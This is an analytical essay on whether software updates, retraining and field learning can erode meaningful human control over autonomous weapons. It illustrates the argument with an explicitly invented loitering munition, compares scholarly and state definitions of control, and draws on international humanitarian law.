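# Loss of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons through growing complexity and software updates

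## Autonomous weapons and the ways their software changes

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have used simple ones since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and some newer types circle over a battlefield in search of radars. Most states say that people must keep control over such weapons, a standard often called "meaningful human control", and a state can check for that control before it fields a weapon. After that check, however, engineers correct the software, analysts load new target data, and developers retrain the parts that learned their behaviour from examples. These changes might take a weapon out of human control without anyone deciding that it should happen.

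### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lethal autonomous weapon systems still had no legally binding definition in November 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research staff. The closest to an agreed definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In paragraph 25 of a report adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, the group describes such a system as a "combination" of at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

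The important word in the characterization is "capable". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understanding on which the group had worked. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a system's design purpose and primary function make no difference, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals in those terms. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the characterization by selling a weapon as an aid to its operator if the same weapon can also attack unaided.

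It also brings software into the definition, because much of what a modern weapon can do depends on its code. Take a drone that finds vehicles and waits for a person to press "approve". If a new version stops waiting whenever the radio link drops, the drone can now attack by itself, with the same airframe, camera and warhead as before. (Whether it was already "capable" when only that waiting step held it back is a question the wording leaves open.)

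The chair also explained that paragraph 25 excludes weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the personnel have determined themselves, such as one formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system determines which members of it to engage, the weapon still falls within the characterization.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, finds a further complication in the word "combination". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari says suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the adopted wording, the parts need only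 operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may detect a candidate target, another may validate it and another may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Sari argues that the combination that makes up the weapon is therefore "not static" and that people cannot always determine it in advance.

The chair told delegations that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this. If Sari is right, a change to a distant computer that sorts radar signals can count as a change to the weapon, even if nobody has touched the munition or told its crew. Fewer such changes would count under the chair's reading, but a signal sorter that the munition cannot work without would be part of the weapon under either wording.

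An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Some of the literature reserves "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) notes, but paragraph 25 does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, counts even mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A mine and a computerised gun both follow the three steps set out in *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019): sensors produce data about the surroundings, an analysis of those data determines what to do, and force is applied, all without a person's involvement. The analysis compares the data with a target profile, a generalized description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user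 therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

### Where the person stands

Military writers sort weapons by the person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun for defense against missiles, can work this way. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it can detect, track and fire without operator input. Weapons of this type allow a supervisor to break off the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, as with a mine. US policy also classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology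 is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Paragraph 25 covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons, because a supervised weapon can still attack if its supervisor does nothing.

According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and most operate where there are no civilians. Human supervision is reassuring only if the supervisor exercises judgment. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the United States told the expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgment. One cause of such reflexive approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

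Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as whether the operator can override the machine, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the machine's performance. This distinction is useful for thinking about updates because a new version can leave the override unchanged but alter the performance that the operator's trust depends on.

### An invented weapon, and the law it must meet

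The example munition and all its figures are invented. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. Version 1.0 searches an area of 20 km², roughly a square 4.5 km on a side, for 20 minutes and attacks only air-defence radars. When it finds one, it alerts its operator and dives at the radar unless the operator vetoes the attack within 30 seconds. Version 1.0 is called the reviewed version because it has passed full testing and legal review (a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon). The manufacturer issues a software update every month.

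The operator is on the loop. The munition falls under paragraph 25 because it can attack without anyone's intervention, the attack can kill the radar's crew, and "air-defence radars" is a category rather than a set of radars that somebody has picked out. The Israeli Harpy and Harop are real weapons of this general kind.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets three rules that any attack with the munition must meet:

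- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at military objectives and combatants, so the munition may strike an air-defence radar but not a civilian airport's weather radar.
- **Proportionality:** the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, so a commander may have to spare an outdated radar that stands beside an occupied block of flats.
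- **Precautions in attack:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by checking recent images of the search area for civilian radars before launch.

These duties fall on people. The commander decides where and when the munition flies but does not know which radar it will strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike that could occur anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. For version 1.0, that means considering anything within those 20 km² that could match the target profile during those 20 minutes, including a civilian radar that someone switches on in the nineteenth minute.

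Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object attacked, so the commander cannot fully meet it at launch, when nobody yet knows which object that will be. The proportionality judgment must also wait, because it requires a verified military target. Sari's argument gives more weight to what happens after launch, in the machine's matching and the operator's 30 seconds, while the ICRC's gives more weight to the commander's forecast. Both depend on somebody knowing how the weapon responds to what its sensors detect, and an update can change that response.

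Radars are an easy case compared with other targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars, because these are much less likely to be civilian at the moment of the strike. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and commuters by noon. The problems that updates cause for the example munition would therefore probably be worse for a weapon that targets vehicles or people.

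### Four kinds of change

An update is any change to a fielded weapon's software, data or trained model. A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by people. Updates differ widely. The table gives the usual pattern, though practice will vary between armed forces and manufacturers.

| Change | Who makes it | What the operator sees | Can people read its effects from the code? |
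|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix | Engineers at the manufacturer or in the armed forces | A new version number, perhaps with a note | Mostly, by comparing the old lines with the new |
| New target or mission data | Intelligence analysts and mission planners | A new file, or an extra entry in a list | Not from the code, which stays the same, but often from the data |
| Retrained model | Developers, often with recordings from the armed forces | Usually the same screen and the same labels | No; they have to run the model and test it |
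| Learning during use | Nobody at the time; the designers allowed for it earlier | Often nothing | No; at launch the change has not happened yet |

Suppose engineers discover that the munition's 20-minute clock restarts whenever the radio link drops, so the munition can search for longer than the commander intended. They rewrite a few lines, and a colleague can read those lines and say what will now happen. In a large program the colleague can be less sure, because distant parts of the code can depend on each other in ways that nobody wrote down. Even then, engineers can usually trace a fault back to its cause. Fixing the clock gives the commander more control than before, so an update does not in itself reduce control.

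Analysts might update the target data by adding the signature of a radar that the enemy has just brought into service. The munition would then attack something it would have ignored the day before, even though its code is unchanged. Such an update can matter more legally than a long list of code fixes, but it is easy to treat as routine because loading data is part of preparing a mission. Choosing target data is also one of the clearest ways people direct such a weapon. Sari reports the common assumption that operators define the target sets for autonomous weapons. Whether a new entry strengthens or weakens control depends a good deal on whether the commander knows about it and whether anyone has checked it against the civilian radars in the area.

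Retraining is a newer practice. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of military decision-support systems, which advise people and apply no force themselves, have moved from writing rules by hand to training on large amounts of data. This can allow them to retrain the systems as needed when conditions change quickly. One task the paper lists for these systems, recognising tanks and weapons in live sensor feeds, is close to what a munition must do to find its target. Retraining is attractive because when an enemy alters its radars, a model retrained on recent recordings can take account of the change.

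Learning during use is the most extreme kind of software change, because the weapon's behaviour changes in the field without a new release. Two weapons with the same version number could behave differently after a week in different places, and an enemy who understood how they learn could feed them misleading signals. The ICRC singles out weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation, saying they may be indiscriminate by nature if users can no longer understand or predict what they will do. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A gun on a ship has years to learn, while a munition that destroys itself within 20 minutes has little time unless it passes its recordings on to others.

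### Why a trained model is harder to predict than written rules

A written rule for the munition might be to attack if a signal lies in a certain frequency band, its pulses repeat at a certain rate, and its source is inside the search area. Anyone who can read the rule can work out whether it calls for an attack on the source of a signal that no one has recorded. If engineers widen the frequency band a little, the rule gives a different result only for signals in the added part of the band.

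Developers build a trained model differently, by collecting thousands of recordings and labelling each one as an air-defence radar or as something else. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until the model's answers agree with the labels. None of these numbers stands for "air-defence radar", and reading them does not tell an engineer how the model will respond to a signal unlike those in the collection. The same model will normally give the same answer to the same recording every time, but people cannot know what that answer will be without running the model.

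A model can perform well for the wrong reason. If all the recordings of military radars came from open desert and all the civilian ones from cities, the model may have learned to tell desert from city, and the mistake will stay hidden until the munition flies over a town. Retraining can change any of the model's parameters, so developers who add examples of one new radar may also unintentionally change how the model classifies an old one.

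Written rules have their own weaknesses. An enemy can evade a simple rule by changing frequency, and a set of several thousand rules that refer to one another can behave in ways its designers did not expect. A trained model may well make fewer mistakes than the rules it replaces, in which case refusing to use it would also lead to deaths. Still, the ICRC sees a trend towards more complex AI in autonomous weapons and is concerned that it makes their effects harder to predict. A weapon can become more accurate and less predictable at the same time. Version 1.1 of the example munition may make fewer errors than version 1.0, but those errors may be new to its operator, who has 30 seconds to catch them. After a year of monthly updates, the munition is twelve versions past the one that passed review, and its operator may have trained on any of them.

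## Choosing a definition of meaningful human control

A reviewer must define meaningful human control before judging whether an update has taken a weapon out of it. States have not agreed on a definition, and scholars have proposed many. Version 1.0 of the example munition, before any updates, would meet several of the scholars' definitions and fail at least one.

### Where the phrase came from

Concern about human control over weapons predates the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that a group of experts warned of losing such control in a 2010 statement from Berlin, and that a 2012 US directive used the words "human control" in one of its definitions. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the British campaigning organisation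 Article 36, added the word "meaningful". Article 36 announced the paper in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Article 36 wanted international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

In a background paper for diplomats three years later, Article 36 based the requirement on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and the second is that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each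 press fires a weapon, a human fires every shot without knowing the target or the reason.

These premises imply that people need substantial control, but they don't establish how much is enough. Article 36 chose "meaningful" to mark that open question. Heather Roff began working on the idea with Article 36's Richard Moyes in 2014. In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), she recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states into talks on a binding prohibition.

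At a CCW expert meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion. Speakers often didn't say what should be controlled, though, and UNIDIR asked what should follow "meaningful human control over". It could be the weapon, its critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) or the individual attack. A person can have one of these kinds of control without the others. An operator who can switch the example munition off has control over the weapon. An operator who selects the radar as the target has control over a critical function. A commander who has worked out what might happen in those 20 km² during those 20 minutes, and launches on that basis, has some control over the attack even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

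### Control over each attack

The fullest account of Article 36's own reading comes from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They name four elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely, and allows its users to find out why it did what it did.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the workings of the weapon and the place where it will operate.
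- Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person starts the weapon while the information is still relevant, and there is some way to stop it in time.
- Accountability to a certain standard. Identifiable people answer for what they start, and so do the organisations that built and supplied the weapon.

All four come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes treat how much of each is enough as a political choice. They also allow "timely" intervention to mean anything from picoseconds to days and to come from another system, so an automatic cut-off might count.

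They insist much more firmly that people must exercise control at the tactical level. IHL places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, so a person must apply legal judgment to every attack. Approving a month-long campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

Much therefore depends on what counts as one attack. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but nobody has settled how far apart the strikes may be or how long the attack may last. Article 36 fears that autonomy will broaden the concept. If a commander could send munitions to hunt radars across a province for a week and call it one attack, a single judgment would cover dozens of strikes that no one had thought about. In a given environment, a larger area and a longer flight make the result harder to predict,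 which in Article 36's view means less control. Version 1.0 carries one warhead and can fly for only 20 minutes, so its flight is easy to treat as one attack.

### What armed forces already accept

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, started from weapons already in use. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without anyone pressing a button for each one. Few people regard these weapons as out of control, and from what such cases have in common, Horowitz and Scharre derived three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The design, testing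 and training must be good enough to give them effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre object to a stricter proposal that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, made in 2014. The committee wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. A definition that almost no weapon in history would meet cannot show what is new about autonomy.

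That argument seems right about perfect knowledge but less convincing about the ability to abort. A person who throws a stone has already picked the target, and very little can change while the stone is in the air. The example munition may find its target radar nineteen minutes after launch, when the commander's information about the area is nineteen minutes old.

Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about the purpose of requiring meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to comply with existing law, so a weapon that people can use lawfully needs nothing more. Others see it as an additional rule that would make a weapon illegal if people had too little control over it, even if it hit only lawful targets. Horowitz and Scharre do not take sides, but anyone who wants an additional rule will find their conditions too weak, because the conditions require only that people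 have enough information to act lawfully.

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since revised, requires these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by commanders and operators. Horowitz and Scharre list some of its supporting requirements, including an interface that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and time limits on operation. But the directive sets no single level of judgment. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quotes the United States as arguing that no "one-size-fits-all" level suits every context, that computers may perform some functions better than people, and that a focus on "control" would obscure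 the real difficulties.

How far this differs from meaningful human control is disputed. UNIDIR considers "judgment" more passive than "control", and a commander could indeed judge well at launch but have no influence afterwards. Roff thinks the two phrases mean essentially the same thing, because under both, the legal duties fall on people, never on the weapon. The difference probably matters a good deal only when the weapon has no working veto.

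### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In 2018 two philosophers at Delft complained that policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed theory of the concept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one on "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions:

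- Tracking: the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person.

That person may be a designer as well as a user, according to the fuller quotation in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*. This interview study applies the conditions to software for doctors.

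Tracking is the degree to which a system's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons change, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains for cars. It does not require anyone to steer the system directly. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars but spare any that the enemy has parked beside a hospital. On its own, version 1.0 of the munition responds to the reason for attacking but not to the reason for holding back. Only the operator can spare a radar beside a hospital, by noticing the hospital and vetoing the attack within 30 seconds. The munition therefore does much better on tracking if "the system" includes its operator.

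Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail their test for meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are too inflexible to adjust to everything morally important around them. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks this argument would also wrongly deny that people control ordinary devices. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) describes an office thermostat on a day when a colleague who could fall ill from the cold is visiting. The thermostat cannot register this moral reason to warm the room, but the person who set it is still in control and has merely forgotten the colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where each bullet lands, and is using that control negligently.

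The gun example shows why it matters how UNIDIR's blank is filled. Wood is right that the shooter controls the weapon, but Article 36 wanted control over the attack, and a person who has no idea where the bullets will land has very little control over that.

### Matching control to the weapon and its use

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) rejects a single standard for every weapon. It starts by assigning the human three roles. First, a person must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not end in an attack on civilians. Second, someone must be able to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime. Third, decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property must be made by a moral agent, which a machine is not.

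How much control this requires depends on the case. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale with five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

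"Bridge rules" then connect weapons to levels through if-then statements about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 1 or 2 applies unless there is an internationally agreed exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 4 only for weapons that purely defend against objects, such as incoming shells. This is partly because people who can only override a machine are especially prone to automation bias. They exclude level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the human is really making the targeting decision. Loitering and learned decision-making are reasons to require more human control.

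The example munition fails this test on the day it enters service. The operator's veto puts it at level 4, but it is an offensive weapon, it loiters, and it can kill a radar's crew. States could agree to an exception at level 3 for places without civilians, such as deserts, but the operator would then have to approve each attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give an example that suggests this definition is not too strict. The Brimstone, a British missile, can search for targets inside a box that its operator designates. An early version worked only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. An armed force can therefore find such autonomy unacceptable in practice, though rules of engagement are orders for a particular campaign and can be stricter than the law.

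The Dutch government has taken nearly the opposite position, known as the "wider loop", that commanders exercise enough control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control during planning has some use against targets that planners have already located. They consider it largely unhelpful for weapons that search for targets, because the facts that justified the launch may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. A newer model of the Harpy, for example, can search for up to nine hours.

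*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report from the ICRC and SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, falls between these positions. It combines three types of measure. Users can limit the weapon, for example to certain targets, a small area or a short time. They can control the environment by choosing a place without civilians or keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. The right mixture depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the user, so a weapon used over open sea may need less supervision than one used near a town.

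Boulanin and colleagues argue that users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgment and intent in each attack, which includes effective influence over how the weapon functions. Many people contribute earlier, from designers to mission planners, but their work cannot replace control at the point of use. The report also warns against treating any human approval as sufficient. If operators approve a program's choices without scrutiny, an apparently remote-controlled weapon is in effect autonomous.

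### Control exercised in advance

Some writers think this puts too much weight on what people do after launch. *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog that does not state ICRC policy, argues that because people write the software, whatever the weapon does follows from their instructions, barring malfunctions. The choice is therefore between a decision humans make live and a decision process they specified earlier. On this view, control is meaningful if people take whatever human or technical measures are necessary for the operation to follow the commander's intent and the law. Those measures may or may not include keeping a person in or on the loop.

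A commenter on the post wrote that humans and algorithms decide in different ways, and called for a closer look at whether a programmer's design choices correspond to the weapon's later assessment that an object is a military objective. They may not correspond even when the software follows written rules, and the doubt is greater for trained models, whose behaviour nobody wrote down. The post's author does require developers to verify any learned behaviour, so the argument depends on how well they can do that.

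*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander specifies beforehand what a weapon may and may not do while it is out of contact. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, and they would rehearse the mission in simulation before the commander signed. The simulation would slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speed up those that do almost nothing for days. To sign responsibly, the commander would need to know the system's capabilities, the logic of its programs and the conditions under which it halts.

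Devitt notes that a medical care directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with doctors than if it records a single talk. Commanders could face a similar standard. But the comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders impose them on others, so a commander's consent cannot justify those risks as a patient's can. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for a similar directive on their use to be ethical and lawful.

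Wood goes furthest, arguing that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. They get it by choosing the time and place, the sensors, the level of confidence the weapon needs before it attacks, and lists of things it must not strike. For example, soldiers who know that an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided. A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand their decisions over to it. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to analysts, who may come to defer to it even though a human formally makes every choice.

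So for Wood, a person who approves every strike can have less control than one who launches a weapon and walks away. This is plausible and fits Article 36's second premise, but it holds only for users who know the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. Wood also excludes weapons that learn in the field.

Wood also accuses Article 36 of proposing a "ban in disguise", arguing that requiring control over individual attacks would rule out every weapon that works without supervision, including some accepted missile defences. This argument partly depends on treating each warhead that lands as a separate attack, but Roff and Moyes say explicitly that one attack can involve many applications of force. Their requirement that timely intervention be possible is a more serious obstacle to unsupervised weapons, though they would accept intervention by another system.

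Roff has since rejected the idea that the concept ever meant physical control. In the 2024 essay she writes that it concerns processes and rules that humans create and govern, and that no one has physical control over any weapon after release, from a slingshot to a nuclear missile. Requiring physical control could even favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon that would do less harm. This does not return the matter to generals or programmers, because the 2016 paper with Moyes required human judgment on every attack, as well as rules and training before a war and accountability after it.

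Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer, examines this longer chain of people in an article for the Modern War Institute. The article opens with an imaginary drone asking its operator to approve a strike on a vehicle. The operator is still deliberating when the drone attacks, one second before its window to strike closes, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco argues that asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the developers who set the system's limits and the planner who authorised it to strike in that area. People can exercise control over a weapon during design, operational planning and the engagement itself. The stages also affect each other. For example, an operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5 percent chance it is not.

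Trabucco does not claim that these stages together amount to meaningful control, and it would be risky to assume that they do. If designers, planners and operators each rely on the others to catch mistakes, there may be nobody checking.

### The definitions applied to version 1.0

The answers for the example munition depend on a few more invented facts: the commander has checked the search area for civilian radars, the operator has trained on version 1.0 and can see the target's surroundings on a screen, and the radio link is working. The table simplifies each position.

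| Reading | Control over what? | By whom? | When? | Is version 1.0 under control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Each attack | The commander and operator, with designers and institutions behind them | Before, during and after the attack | Probably |
| Horowitz and Scharre | The use of the weapon | Operators and commanders, each for their own decisions | Mainly when they decide to use it | Yes |
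| US directive | The use of force | Commanders and operators | Depends on the context | Probably |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The system's behaviour | At least one designer or user who understands the moral stakes | Whenever the relevant reasons change | Doubtful; tracking depends on the veto |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Selecting and attacking targets | The operator | Before each attack, by default | No; a veto is too little for this weapon |
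| Boulanin and colleagues | The weapon's effects in a specific attack | Those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack | At the point of use, with preparation earlier | Probably |
| *Autonomous control is human control* | The whole operation | Programmers, commanders and operators | Possibly all before launch | Yes, if tests show that it follows intent and law |
| Devitt | What the weapon may do while out of contact | The commander who signs the directive | Before launch | Only with a directive, if the link fails |
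| Wood | The range of possible outcomes | The person who deploys the weapon | Before launch | Yes, if that person knows its limits |
| Trabucco | The system's behaviour | Designers, planners and operators | At every stage | Depends on what each of them did |

Now suppose that jamming cuts the radio link and the munition attacks without giving the operator a chance to veto. For Wood, this changes little if the commander allowed for jamming before launch. Boulanin and colleagues would want tighter limits on the target area to make up for the lost supervision. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the munition can no longer respond to a reason for sparing the radar that arises after launch. The 20-minute cut-off might or might not satisfy Roff and Moyes, because they never say how much intervention is sufficient. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the operator's 30-second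 veto window matters.

### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to solve a problem but leads to bad policy. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes it as "relatively vague and contested" in law. Zamani traces some of the confusion to Article 36's 2013 paper, which used the phrase both for a duty that applies to attacks and for a test of which weapons states should never develop.

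More specific definitions have their own difficulties. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General lists what states think people must retain, including sufficient information and the ability to exercise the judgment that IHL requires, to limit targets, area and duration, and to change the weapon's mission or switch it off. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with technical features and makes no allowance for different types of weapon. Some munitions, for example, cannot return once activated, but it is fairly easy to establish who activated them. Zamani concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield.

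Defenders answer that the vagueness does little harm and may even help. Article 36 points out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out the elements. UNIDIR adds that treaties already prohibit "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either term. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" may help opposing states find common ground. They also think the phrase usefully shifts the debate from defining autonomy to deciding what people must do.

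In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, but they did not reach consensus on what this requires in practice. The expert group has since started using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Ambiguity probably made it easier for states to agree that humans must have a role, but it postponed the question of how much they must do.

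A reviewer who has to approve version 1.1 must answer that question sooner than diplomats do. Almost all the definitions at least require somebody to understand what the weapon is likely to do where they use it. The two-part requirement from Boulanin and colleagues is a reasonable working standard because it includes this foresight and adds influence over each attack. A state that follows Amoroso and Tamburrini would also need to change the munition before fielding it, so that the operator chooses the radar.

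## How control can erode under each definition

A reviewer who has found version 1.0 of the example munition to be under meaningful human control knows nothing yet about version 1.12. A later version might fail the same definition without anyone having decided that it should. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The reviewed version is under meaningful human control because a certain condition holds. The chosen definition determines which condition that is.
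2. Whether the condition holds depends on how the weapon behaves and on what its users know and can do.
3. Updates can change these things enough to make the condition false, either in one large step or in many small ones.
4. People do not always check the condition again after an update, and some checks would miss the change.
5. Therefore a weapon can leave meaningful human control while the people responsible for it still believe that they have it.

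The conclusion is only that this can happen, not that it usually does. Premise 3 is enough for a loss of control, and premise 4 explains why nobody would notice it. Not everyone would accept premise 1. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, version 1.0 was never under control, so there was no control for updates to erode. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can be meaningfully in control of AI-supported weapons at all, even with an operator present. Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that such systems "progressively close the spaces" that human moral agency needs. Anyone who agrees will think that updates further weaken control that was already inadequate.

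### Understanding

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts say operators must (1) understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, (2) understand the situation around the target, and (3) be able to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting them. Knowledge of the system's weaknesses is especially likely to become outdated after a software update, because the update changes the weapon without changing what the operator knows.

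Suppose version 1.0 of the munition's software sometimes mistakes a certain weather radar for a military one, and operators learn in training to watch for this error. Developers then retrain the model. Version 1.5 recognises weather radars well but confuses some civilian harbour radars with military ones. Its operators still watch for the weather radar error and don't know about the harbour radar error.

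Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets out what it takes to know something about a weapon or a target. On the traditional account, the belief must be true and the person must have good reason for it. An update can make a belief false, as with the harbour radars, or leave it true but remove the reason for holding it. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there, so the soldier is right by luck. An operator who trusts version 1.6 because of tests on version 1.0 is in much the same position, even if the two versions behave alike.

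Devitt also uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether a person would still believe something if it were false. An operator who hears nothing about updates would trust the munition whether or not it had changed, and so is unlikely to notice a change. Developers have a better chance if they compare versions, but they can't simply read a trained model to see how it works. Schwarz makes the same point about the game-playing program AlphaGo, whose makers could specify the result they wanted but could not necessarily follow how the program reached it.

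### Time to intervene

If control depends on intervention, someone must receive a warning, have a working link, and have enough time to understand the situation and stop the attack. An operator would notice at once if an update cut the veto window from 30 seconds to 15, but other losses are harder to spot. For example, an update to the ground station might let one operator supervise three munitions. If the operator needs 12 seconds to compare the picture of a target with the map, two simultaneous alerts take 24 seconds to check, which just fits within the window. Three take 36, so at least one munition will attack unchecked, even though the veto window is still 30 seconds in every document.

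Real weapons put their operators under this kind of pressure. According to Bode and Watts, the Russian S-400 air-defence system responds in an estimated 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. They also mention an upgrade that reportedly made Goalkeeper, a ship's gun for shooting down missiles, faster at detecting and changing targets, partly through new algorithms. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as people could manually. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, an article for the European Research Council, Ruigrok (2026) quotes Bode as saying that human supervisors sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide.

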